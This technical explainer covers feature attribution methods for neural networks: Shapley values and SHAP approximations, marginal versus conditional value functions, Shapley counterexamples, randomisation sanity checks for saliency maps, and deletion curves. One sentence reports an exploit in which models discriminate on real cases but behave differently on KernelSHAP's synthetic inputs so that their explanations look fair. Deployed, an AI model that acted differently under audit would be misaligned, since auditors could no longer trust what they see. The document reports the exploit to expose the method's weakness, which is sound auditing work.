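The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. With three variables, the fraction is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 when i comes second after a given variable, and 1/3 when i comes last.

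### Why the formula is unique

The Shapley value satisfies completeness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three axioms that single it out among all ways of dividing the total:

- Symmetry: two variables get the same score if they add the same amount to every set.
- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
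- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each variable's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Only one formula satisfies the axioms because every value function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of simple pieces, and the axioms determine how to divide each piece. Each piece equals a fixed amount when all the variables in a particular set are present and zero otherwise. In the example network with baseline (0, 0), the pieces are 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0.5 for the pair. The variables in a piece's set are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and the dummy axiom gives every other variable zero. By additivity, each variable's attribution is the sum of its shares, which is 2 + 0.25 for x1 and 1 + 0.25 for x2. The Shapley value therefore splits each interaction equally among the variables that take part in it.

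Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP methods on a similar theorem. Its main requirement, consistency, is that a variable's score must not fall if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much to every set as before. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates either consistency or completeness.

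The uniqueness result is only as convincing as the axioms, and additivity is the hardest to justify. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies the other two axioms by giving dummy variables zero and splitting the total equally among the other variables. It would give 1.75 each to x1 and x2. The rule is useless for a linear model, since variables with large and small coefficients would get the same score.

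They add that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for products. Suppose a model outputs x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each has a mean of zero. At (10, 0.1) the output is 1 and each variable scores 0.5. The equal scores correctly reflect that neither variable adds anything without the other, but they don't show that increasing x2 by 0.1 would double the output, while increasing x1 by 0.1 would raise it by only 1%.

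### Approximating the sum

With n variables, there are 2^n sets to evaluate. That is just over a million sets for 20 variables, and for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten-digit image, the number of sets has 237 digits. Exact computation is NP-hard in general, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so a fast exact method for every model is unlikely to exist. There are shortcuts for linear models and decision trees, but for neural networks, users rely on approximations.

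The simplest approximation averages over a random selection of orders. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model to the network's outputs for different sets of known variables, as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley value:

weight of S = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. With 15 variables, a set of one or 14 variables has a weight of about 0.067, and a set of seven has a weight of about 0.00004. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model must match the output exactly for both.

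In the example network with baseline (0, 0), this forces the two scores to add up to 3.5. The sets containing only x1 or only x2 have equal weights, so KernelSHAP minimises (2 − score of x1)² + (1 − score of x2)². The solution is again 2.25 and 1.25. LIME with a very wide kernel gave the same answer, but the two methods can differ with more variables. If the output is 1 only when three variables are all present, and 0 otherwise, KernelSHAP gives each variable 1/3, while LIME with equal weights gives each 1/4.

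With many variables, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the sets. The fit still forces its scores to add up correctly, so checking completeness can't reveal errors in them, although it can for integrated gradients.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compared sampling methods on tree models, whose exact Shapley values can be computed. With 10 and 79 variables, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs every sampled set with its complement converged fastest. With 280 variables, methods that drew more samples for the variables whose contributions vary most did best. Images have too many sets of pixels for even sampling to work well, so *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) hides groups of pixels instead of single pixels.

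GradientSHAP uses slopes, which makes it practical for large networks. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Draw a baseline at random from a chosen collection, such as the training data.
2. Draw a random point on the straight line from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the slopes at that point and multiply each by the difference between the input and the baseline.
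4. Repeat many times and average the results.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a version of GradientSHAP that adds noise to the input. It notes that the approximation assumes that the input variables are independent and that the model behaves roughly linearly between baseline and input. Without the noise, GradientSHAP estimates expected gradients, which *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) identifies with the Aumann-Shapley value from economics. This differs from the Shapley value because it is computed by increasing all the variables together instead of switching them on one at a time.

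DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT by computing Shapley values for simple components of the network, such as a single ReLU or the maximum of several numbers, and multiplying them backwards through the layers. For a ReLU, this gives the same ratio as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. The method is fast, and it is deterministic once the user has chosen the baselines. However, Chen, Covert and colleagues classify it as biased because combining the components' Shapley values doesn't generally give those of the whole network.

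In the example network, the approximations have these scores for x1 and x2:

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) | Both baselines equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 2.25, 1.25 | 0.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| GradientSHAP, many draws, no noise | 2.29, 1.21 | 0, 1.5 | 1.14, 1.36 |
| DeepSHAP | 2.29, 1.21 | 0, 1.5 | 1.14, 1.36 |

In the last column, the exact values are equal, but both approximations rank x2 first. Drawing more samples would not remove this difference. Anyone who reports "SHAP values" for a network should therefore name the algorithm used.

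### What to do with unknown variables

The calculations so far replaced unknown variables with values from a baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the result Baseline Shapley. It is easy to compute but depends heavily on the baseline, so many users prefer to average over values from the data.

The marginal value function fills in the unknown variables from randomly chosen cases, regardless of the known values, and averages the outputs. The resulting scores equal the baseline Shapley values averaged over those cases. The conditional value function fills in only values that are likely given the known ones.

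The three functions from the discussion of permutation importance, where x1 and x2 are always identical, show how much this matters. If both variables average zero, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are as follows:

| Function | Marginal, x1 and x2 | Conditional, x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 11·x1 − 10·x2 | 11, −10 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Under the conditional value function, knowing either variable determines the other. Whichever comes first raises the expected output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 0.5. In the top row, x2 receives half the credit even though the function doesn't depend on it. The marginal scores distinguish the three functions, but they depend on inputs that never occur. The 11 and −10 come from combinations such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, where the last function would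 output 11.

Kumar and colleagues describe a common case where nearly every marginal query is unrealistic. If someone adds a third variable that is the product of x1 and x2, replacing it independently almost always breaks that relation. They also point to an exploit by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

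The conditional value function avoids these inputs but is much harder to compute. In principle it requires a separate distribution for every set of known variables. Averaging over matching cases rarely works because there are too few of them. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that a dataset will contain very few people who are exactly 5.879 feet tall. They consider it more promising to train a generative model to supply plausible values for the unknown variables, or to train a second network to reproduce the first network's average output from incomplete inputs. Either approach can be wrong, and the error is hard to measure because the true conditional averages are unknown for real data.

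### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, then approximated that function with the marginal one by assuming that the variables are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal function is the correct definition. The inputs to a program cause its output, however the measured quantities affect each other in the outside world. To learn what an input does, one should set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. Setting x1 to a high value gives no information about x2, even if observing a high x1 would suggest that x2 is probably high too. Using Judea Pearl's theory of causation, they show that the marginal value function describes this kind of intervention. They therefore object to attempts to improve SHAP by estimating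 the conditional version more accurately.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They compared both versions with the true contributions in linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors, and the marginal version had smaller errors. But the test was circular, because they defined a variable's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

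Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. They consider marginal scores suitable for their loan example and conditional scores suitable for their gene example. Conditional scores can also help an auditor, because a model that excludes a protected characteristic may still depend on it through correlated variables.

Even when the goal is to learn about the data, the conditional value function may not be the best tool. In the gene experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues also tried elastic net regression, which spreads its weights across correlated genes. Its marginal scores recovered more of the true genes than the original, sparser model's marginal scores did, and about as many as that model's conditional scores. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

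Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the marginal version depends on unrealistic inputs and the conditional version requires extra modelling. Conditional scores also depend on which variables the user includes. Suppose the example network's dataset also contains an exact copy of x2, so that knowing either one reveals the other. When we repeat the calculation from baseline (0, 0), the score of x1 rises from 2.25 to 2.33, while x2 and its copy get 0.58 each, or 1.17 together, compared with 1.25 for x2 alone. The scores change even though the network and its prediction stay the same. Two auditors could therefore get different figures for the same model if only one of them counts a protected characteristic and its proxy as separate variables.

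Knowing which variables influence which could settle how to divide credit between correlated variables. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores that include a variable's indirect effects through the other variables it influences. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Chen, Covert and colleagues object that the causal relations are unknown in the vast majority of applications.

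The marginal version is usually the better default for explaining a particular network because it never credits a variable that the network ignores. It is less trustworthy when the inputs are strongly correlated. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree for every model only if the variables are independent, and they ask authors to report which one they used.

### A variable that guarantees the output but scores zero

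Another objection applies even when the variables are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a model with two variables, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, −1/2 at (0, 0) and 3/2 at (0, 1).

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it. As long as x1 = 1, changing x2 has no effect. The average output is 3/4 when neither variable is known, 1 when only x1 = 1 is known, and 5/4 when only x2 = 1 is known. The two orders give:

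| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The two contributions of x1 cancel, so x1 scores zero even though it determines the output, and the other variable receives the entire attribution. The marginal and conditional value functions give the same result here.

The misleading score can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) use outputs of 1 − 6α at (0, 0) and 1 + 2α at (0, 1), which give x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of α. With α = 100, x2 scores 100 even though changing x2 alone cannot change the prediction of 1.

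Huang and Marques-Silva call a variable relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of variables whose values guarantee the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they found models in which a relevant variable has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that an irrelevant variable can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

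Real models often have continuous inputs and outputs, and the same problem can occur there. Létoffé and colleagues give a continuous function of two variables for which x1 again guarantees the output but scores 0, while x2 scores 1/2. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in publications that rely on SHAP.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. The group now blames only the value function and keeps Shapley's formula. Its corrected value function is 1 if the known values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, knowing x1 gives 1 and knowing only x2 gives 0, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Irrelevant variables always score 0 under this function. For numerical outputs, the user must also decide how small a change counts as no change.

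These scores no longer show the direction or size of an effect, because none of them can be negative and they add up to 1 whatever the output is. They also depend on which input values the user considers possible. In the example network at (2, 1), suppose both variables can range from 0 to 3. Only the two values together guarantee an output of 3.5, so each variable scores 0.5. If x1 can range only from 1.25 to 3, then x2 = 1 alone guarantees that output, and the scores become 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. The choice of range therefore matters much as the choice of baseline does for other methods.

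The corrected scores also take a lot of computation. Létoffé and colleagues say that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing them exactly. Their tool, nuSHAP, averages over random orders, but at each step it must still decide whether a set of values guarantees the prediction. This is hard for a complex network, so nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases. A set fails if the sample contains a case with the same values for those variables but a different prediction. With m variables and n cases, one check takes time proportional to m·n. The answer is exact for the sample, but Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for the model. A set can pass when it shouldn't if the sample contains no counterexample.

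Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few variables. When they ranked SHAP scores by absolute value, the average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a dataset with four variables to about zero on the digits. The two tools measure different things, so low similarity can't show which is better, although Létoffé and colleagues present it as further evidence against SHAP. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281.

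### What a SHAP score measures

Lundberg and Lee present SHAP values as the steps from the average output to the output for one input, so SHAP's defenders can reply that the method was never meant to identify variables that guarantee a prediction. In the counterexample, the steps lead from 3/4 to 1. Fixing x1 at 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if x2 is known, so its average effect is zero.

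The cancellation becomes visible if we compute the scores separately for each baseline:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the comparison with (0, 1), x1 lowered the output by 0.5 and x2 contributed nothing. In the comparison with (0, 0), both inputs raised the output, and x2 gets all of its credit here.

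Janzing and colleagues defend SHAP against a different complaint in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi observed that two variables can receive different scores at the input (2, 2) even when the model just adds them, and saw this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the variable whose value is further from its own average contributes more to the difference between the output and its average.

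This defence shows that the arithmetic is right for the question SHAP addresses, but it doesn't justify reading a score of zero as "this variable doesn't matter", or a positive score as advice to increase the variable. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the second mistake with the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x scores +2. But the output is at its maximum there, so raising x would lower it.

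Létoffé and colleagues chose the counterexample's outputs so that the effects would cancel exactly, and it is unclear how often trained networks behave this way. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the frequency of such functions to future research. But effects partly cancel in any function where a variable raises the output relative to some baselines and lowers it relative to others. It's therefore worth checking how much a score varies between baselines before dismissing a variable whose average score is close to zero.

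## Testing whether an attribution depends on what the network learned

In the example network, the methods described so far give scores from 0 to 2.8 to x1 at (2, 1), and each score follows correctly from its method's rules. A test of the methods therefore has to start from a requirement they should all meet. One such requirement is that an attribution should depend on what the network learned. If a heatmap stays the same when someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers, it can't explain what the network learned from training.

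Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks based on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's weights with random ones, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. Like Olden and Jackson's 2002 test, both compare a real result with a randomised one, but they test the attribution method instead of a variable.

### Replacing the weights

The first check works from the output of the network back to its input:

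1. Compute the saliency map of an image on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. Compute the map of the same image again.
3. Replace the weights of the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained.

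In the example network, the top layer consists of the output weights, 1 and −1. The table shows the scores of x1 and x2 at (2, 1) with these weights and with three replacements.

| Output weights | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Garson's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 (original) | 0, 1.5 | 2, 1 | 73%, 27% |
| 0.5, −2 | −3, 1.5 | 1, 0.5 | 73%, 27% |
| −1.5, 0.5 | −2, −1.75 | 1, −0.25 | 73%, 27% |
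| 0.8, 0.6 | 2.8, 0.5 | 2.8, 0.5 | 73%, 27% |

The gradient changes in size and sign. Guided backpropagation gives x1 the larger score every time. In the second row its scores are exactly half the original ones, so a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would look identical to the original. Garson's score can't change, because the output weights cancel out of its formula.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the check on Inception v3, a large image classifier, randomising it in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used four measures of similarity. The first two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one with signed values and one with absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1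 if they are identical. The fourth was the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of an image. When they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps did not change on any of the networks, however many layers were random. One network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network whose weights were all random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

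The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the other three measures stayed high, and a bird in one of the pictures remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation.

The measures also gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing.

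### Training on shuffled labels

The second check keeps the training procedure but breaks the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing datasets and trained new networks until they classified more than 95% of the training examples correctly. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising the examples, so accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared each network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

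The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but their scores were still positive over most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign while the digit stayed visible. An analyst who saw only the memorising network's maps could easily accept them as explanations.

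This check tests for a different failure from the first, because a network trained on shuffled labels has learned a great deal, though nothing useful, while one with random weights has learned nothing. If a map of a medical scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not show how the scan relates to the diagnosis. The check also takes more computation than the first because it requires training another network.

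### Why an insensitive map can look convincing

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output still traces the outlines of objects, and people tend to read an outlined bird as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can arise in a very simple network, which slides one filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Take a single row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 5, and a filter with the arbitrary weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.9. Where the row is constant, the filter's output is positive and every unit is active, so the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.2. At the first pixel with the value 5, the filter gives 0.5·1 − 1.2·5 + 0.9·5 = −1,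 so that unit switches off. This changes the slopes for the last 1 and the first two 5s to −0.3, 1.4 and −0.7. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. Nie and colleagues go further for guided backpropagation, explaining that it partly reconstructs the image.

Methods that multiply by the input can produce a convincing picture simply because the product retains the input's structure. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure still dominated the result. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is 0 and therefore scores 0, whatever the network does.

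### What survives when the top is random

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on the weight check, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the class score fell. This held for three networks and 1,000 images. Binder and four of his co-authors had also co-written the 2015 paper on LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

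One argument is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can. A faithful map must then give that patch a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues randomised every layer of VGG-16 above the twelfth. In LRP maps for three photographs, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick still stood out against the lake and the grass.

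Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose a unit with random weights receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and every large one is at least K times any small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

(1/π) · arctan( √(n_S/n_L) / K )

For groups of equal size, this is 25% when K = 1 but only about 3% when K = 10, so bright regions of the lower layers' output will usually dominate the map whatever the random weights are. The proof covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples for whole networks.

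Randomising one layer may hardly change a network's output. In a ResNet, for example, skip connections carry a layer's input past it. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a faithful attribution map should have changed little.

The last point doesn't apply to the main version of the check, which randomizes the output layer first. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that this immediately reduced accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.001, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Intact lower layers also can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps barely changed on networks with no trained weights left. Binder and colleagues have shown that some similarity between maps is legitimate, but they haven't shown that this justifies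 the nearly complete similarity seen with guided backpropagation.

Randomizing the layers from the bottom up avoids leaving trained features in place. When Hedström and colleagues tried this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, SSIM fell faster for every method than in the usual order. Guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had looked almost unaffected in that order, responded more to the weights. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

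### How the similarity measure decides the verdict

Binder and colleagues' other argument concerns noise. The part of SSIM that compares the patterns in two patches A and B is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the covariance is zero, the result is close to zero, which counts as the best possible score. Random noise achieves this. In their supplement, Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for squared error.

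Noise can hide complete insensitivity to the weights. Suppose a method adds fresh noise to the same picture every time, whatever the weights. If the noise has nine times the picture's variance, the correlation between two of the method's maps would be only 0.1, so it would appear to pass the test. The noise in a gradient map does depend on the weights, because it consists of the network's true slopes. Low similarity between gradient maps is therefore evidence of sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the gradient explains the prediction better than a smoother method does.

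Taking absolute values has the opposite effect. Suppose an image has four black pixels with the value 0 and four white ones with the value 1. For the white pixels, the trained network's slopes are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the random network's are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Gradient times input gives the black pixels a score of 0 for both networks. The two networks' signed scores have a correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of 1. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference between signed and absolute scores. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs.

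The test result also depends on how the maps are scaled. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to run from −1 to 1, so a single extreme pixel can determine the size of all the other scores. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing each map by the root mean square of its scores instead.

Two similarity measures can give very different results on the same maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation map and compares the map before and after randomising all the weights. The two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means they are proportional, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores because unrelated maps can also score highly. For example, two unrelated maps whose scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have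 a cosine similarity of about 0.96. A similarity score therefore needs to be compared with the score for unrelated maps of the same kind, and comparing gradient maps with noise doesn't provide that reference for smooth maps.

### How the task decides it

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have produced some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network's map may highlight it because the digit determines the label. The maps will then agree even if the method is sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object too.

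They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

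Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed all three. On the espresso and baboon, the maps of a random network and of a network that had not been fine-tuned covered both pictures, while the fine-tuned network's map covered only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

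Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and it doesn't overturn the earlier failures. A user still gets nearly the same map from a trained digit classifier as from an untrained one. The experiments also compare different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared classes within one trained network and found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed. A method can locate the parts of an image that a network has learned to use without showing why the network scored one class above another.

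### Two repaired versions

Hedström and colleagues designed two replacements for the weight check. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing them. This made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation or the z⁺ rule. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap remained, so noise explains only part of it.

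The efficient version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Hedström and colleagues measure a map's complexity by sorting its scores into 100 bins and computing the entropy, −Σ p·log(p), where p is the share of scores in each bin. The entropy is zero if all the scores fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly across the bins. They reason that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should look more random.

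They compared ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method ranked first on all four. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. As a control, they included an attribution made of random numbers. It ranked lower than under the original check, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it.

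The entropy measure also has a flaw, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores occur. If randomisation moved all the high scores from a bird to a branch, the entropy wouldn't change and the method would score zero, even though its explanation had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the randomisation tests are, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the weights are disturbed slightly, and different results when they are disturbed severely. Across 16 settings, the original check averaged 0.61, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65. The original never scored highest, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. All ten attribution methods produced maps that changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so they all pass if the only requirement is that a map depends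 on the weights at all.

### How researchers use the check now

The weight check has become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists it among the measures of fidelity, with versions that randomise the layers all at once, from the top down, or from the bottom up.

The check is hard to pass for methods that use only non-negative weights. Sixt and colleagues found that maps barely depend on the class when relevance passes back through such weights alone. SplitLRP, the version of LRP that Zimmermann and Loho designed for their split network, works this way, so its maps should change little when only the top layers are random. Some similarity would also follow from Binder and colleagues' argument, since the lower layers keep their trained weights. Comparing SplitLRP's maps for two classes on the trained network would help separate the two causes.

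*Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and reports HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores instead. This only partly meets the criticism, which also covers rank correlation and warns against absolute values. In the paper's tests, LIME and KernelSHAP passed in an odd way when every layer of ResNet-50 was random. The output no longer depended on which superpixels were present, so both methods produced constant maps. These are assigned a similarity of 0 by convention, which is the result expected of a sensitive method.

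Some versions of the test are harder to interpret. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, using 32 images per run. Ten layers are a smaller share of a deeper network, so results are harder to compare across networks of different depths. *LAYER* (2025), which scores layers of tissue in a study of low back pain, re-initialises the network and treats a significant drop in the average size of the scores as confirmation that they rely on learned weights. A drop in size isn't enough to establish this, because a random network may have smaller slopes. Dividing both output weights of the example network by ten, for instance, would shrink its gradient scores to a tenth without changing their pattern.

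### What a pass and a fail license

A failed test shows that a map barely depends on the weights that the test replaced, for that network, task and similarity measure. That is reason enough not to use the method there to debug the model or explain why it predicted a class. The method may still have other uses, since a map that doesn't depend on the top layers may still show what the lower ones respond to. Before accepting a failed result, a user should repeat the test with all the layers randomised and, if the signs carry meaning, with signed scores.

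A pass supports a much weaker conclusion. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator, and printed the resulting noise as a heatmap, would pass perfectly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless reports low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the regions its maps highlight are what the model sees. Binder and colleagues accept the check only as a yes-or-no test and object to ranking methods by their similarity scores. Finding out whether the highlighted inputs drive the prediction requires a separate test that changes the inputs and keeps the trained weights fixed.

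## Testing an attribution by deleting inputs and by retraining

If a heatmap ranks an image's pixels correctly, replacing the highest-ranked pixels should quickly lower the network's score for the class, and replacing the lowest-ranked pixels should barely change it. Tests based on this idea estimate an attribution's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model does, not how sensible it looks to people.

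### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the network's output as the user replaces inputs with a baseline value, a few at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. A smaller area under the curve indicates a better attribution. For an insertion curve, the user starts with every input at its baseline value and restores the highest-scoring inputs first, so a larger area is better.

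The class probabilities in this table are invented:

| Pixels replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the heatmap's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for the heatmap is

0.25 · (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation gives 0.54 for the random order, so this heatmap did better than chance.

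*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes a closely related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). AOPC is the sum of the drops in output after each of L steps, divided by L + 1 and averaged over all images. For the invented heatmap it is (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85)/5 = 0.55. Users can also remove the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which case a low AOPC is better.

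The choice of baseline can change which ranking is better. In the example network at (2, 1), replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output more than replacing x2 with 0, so the better ranking puts x1 first. With baseline (1, 0), replacing x1 lowers the output from 3.5 to 3 and replacing x2 lowers it to 2, so the better ranking puts x2 first. Gradient times input scores x1 at zero, so it passes the test only with the second baseline.

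### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations only select a set of inputs, such as the five most important words in a review. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for such a set R, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write as follows, with s for the predicted class's probability:

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(input without R)

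sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on R. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means R alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

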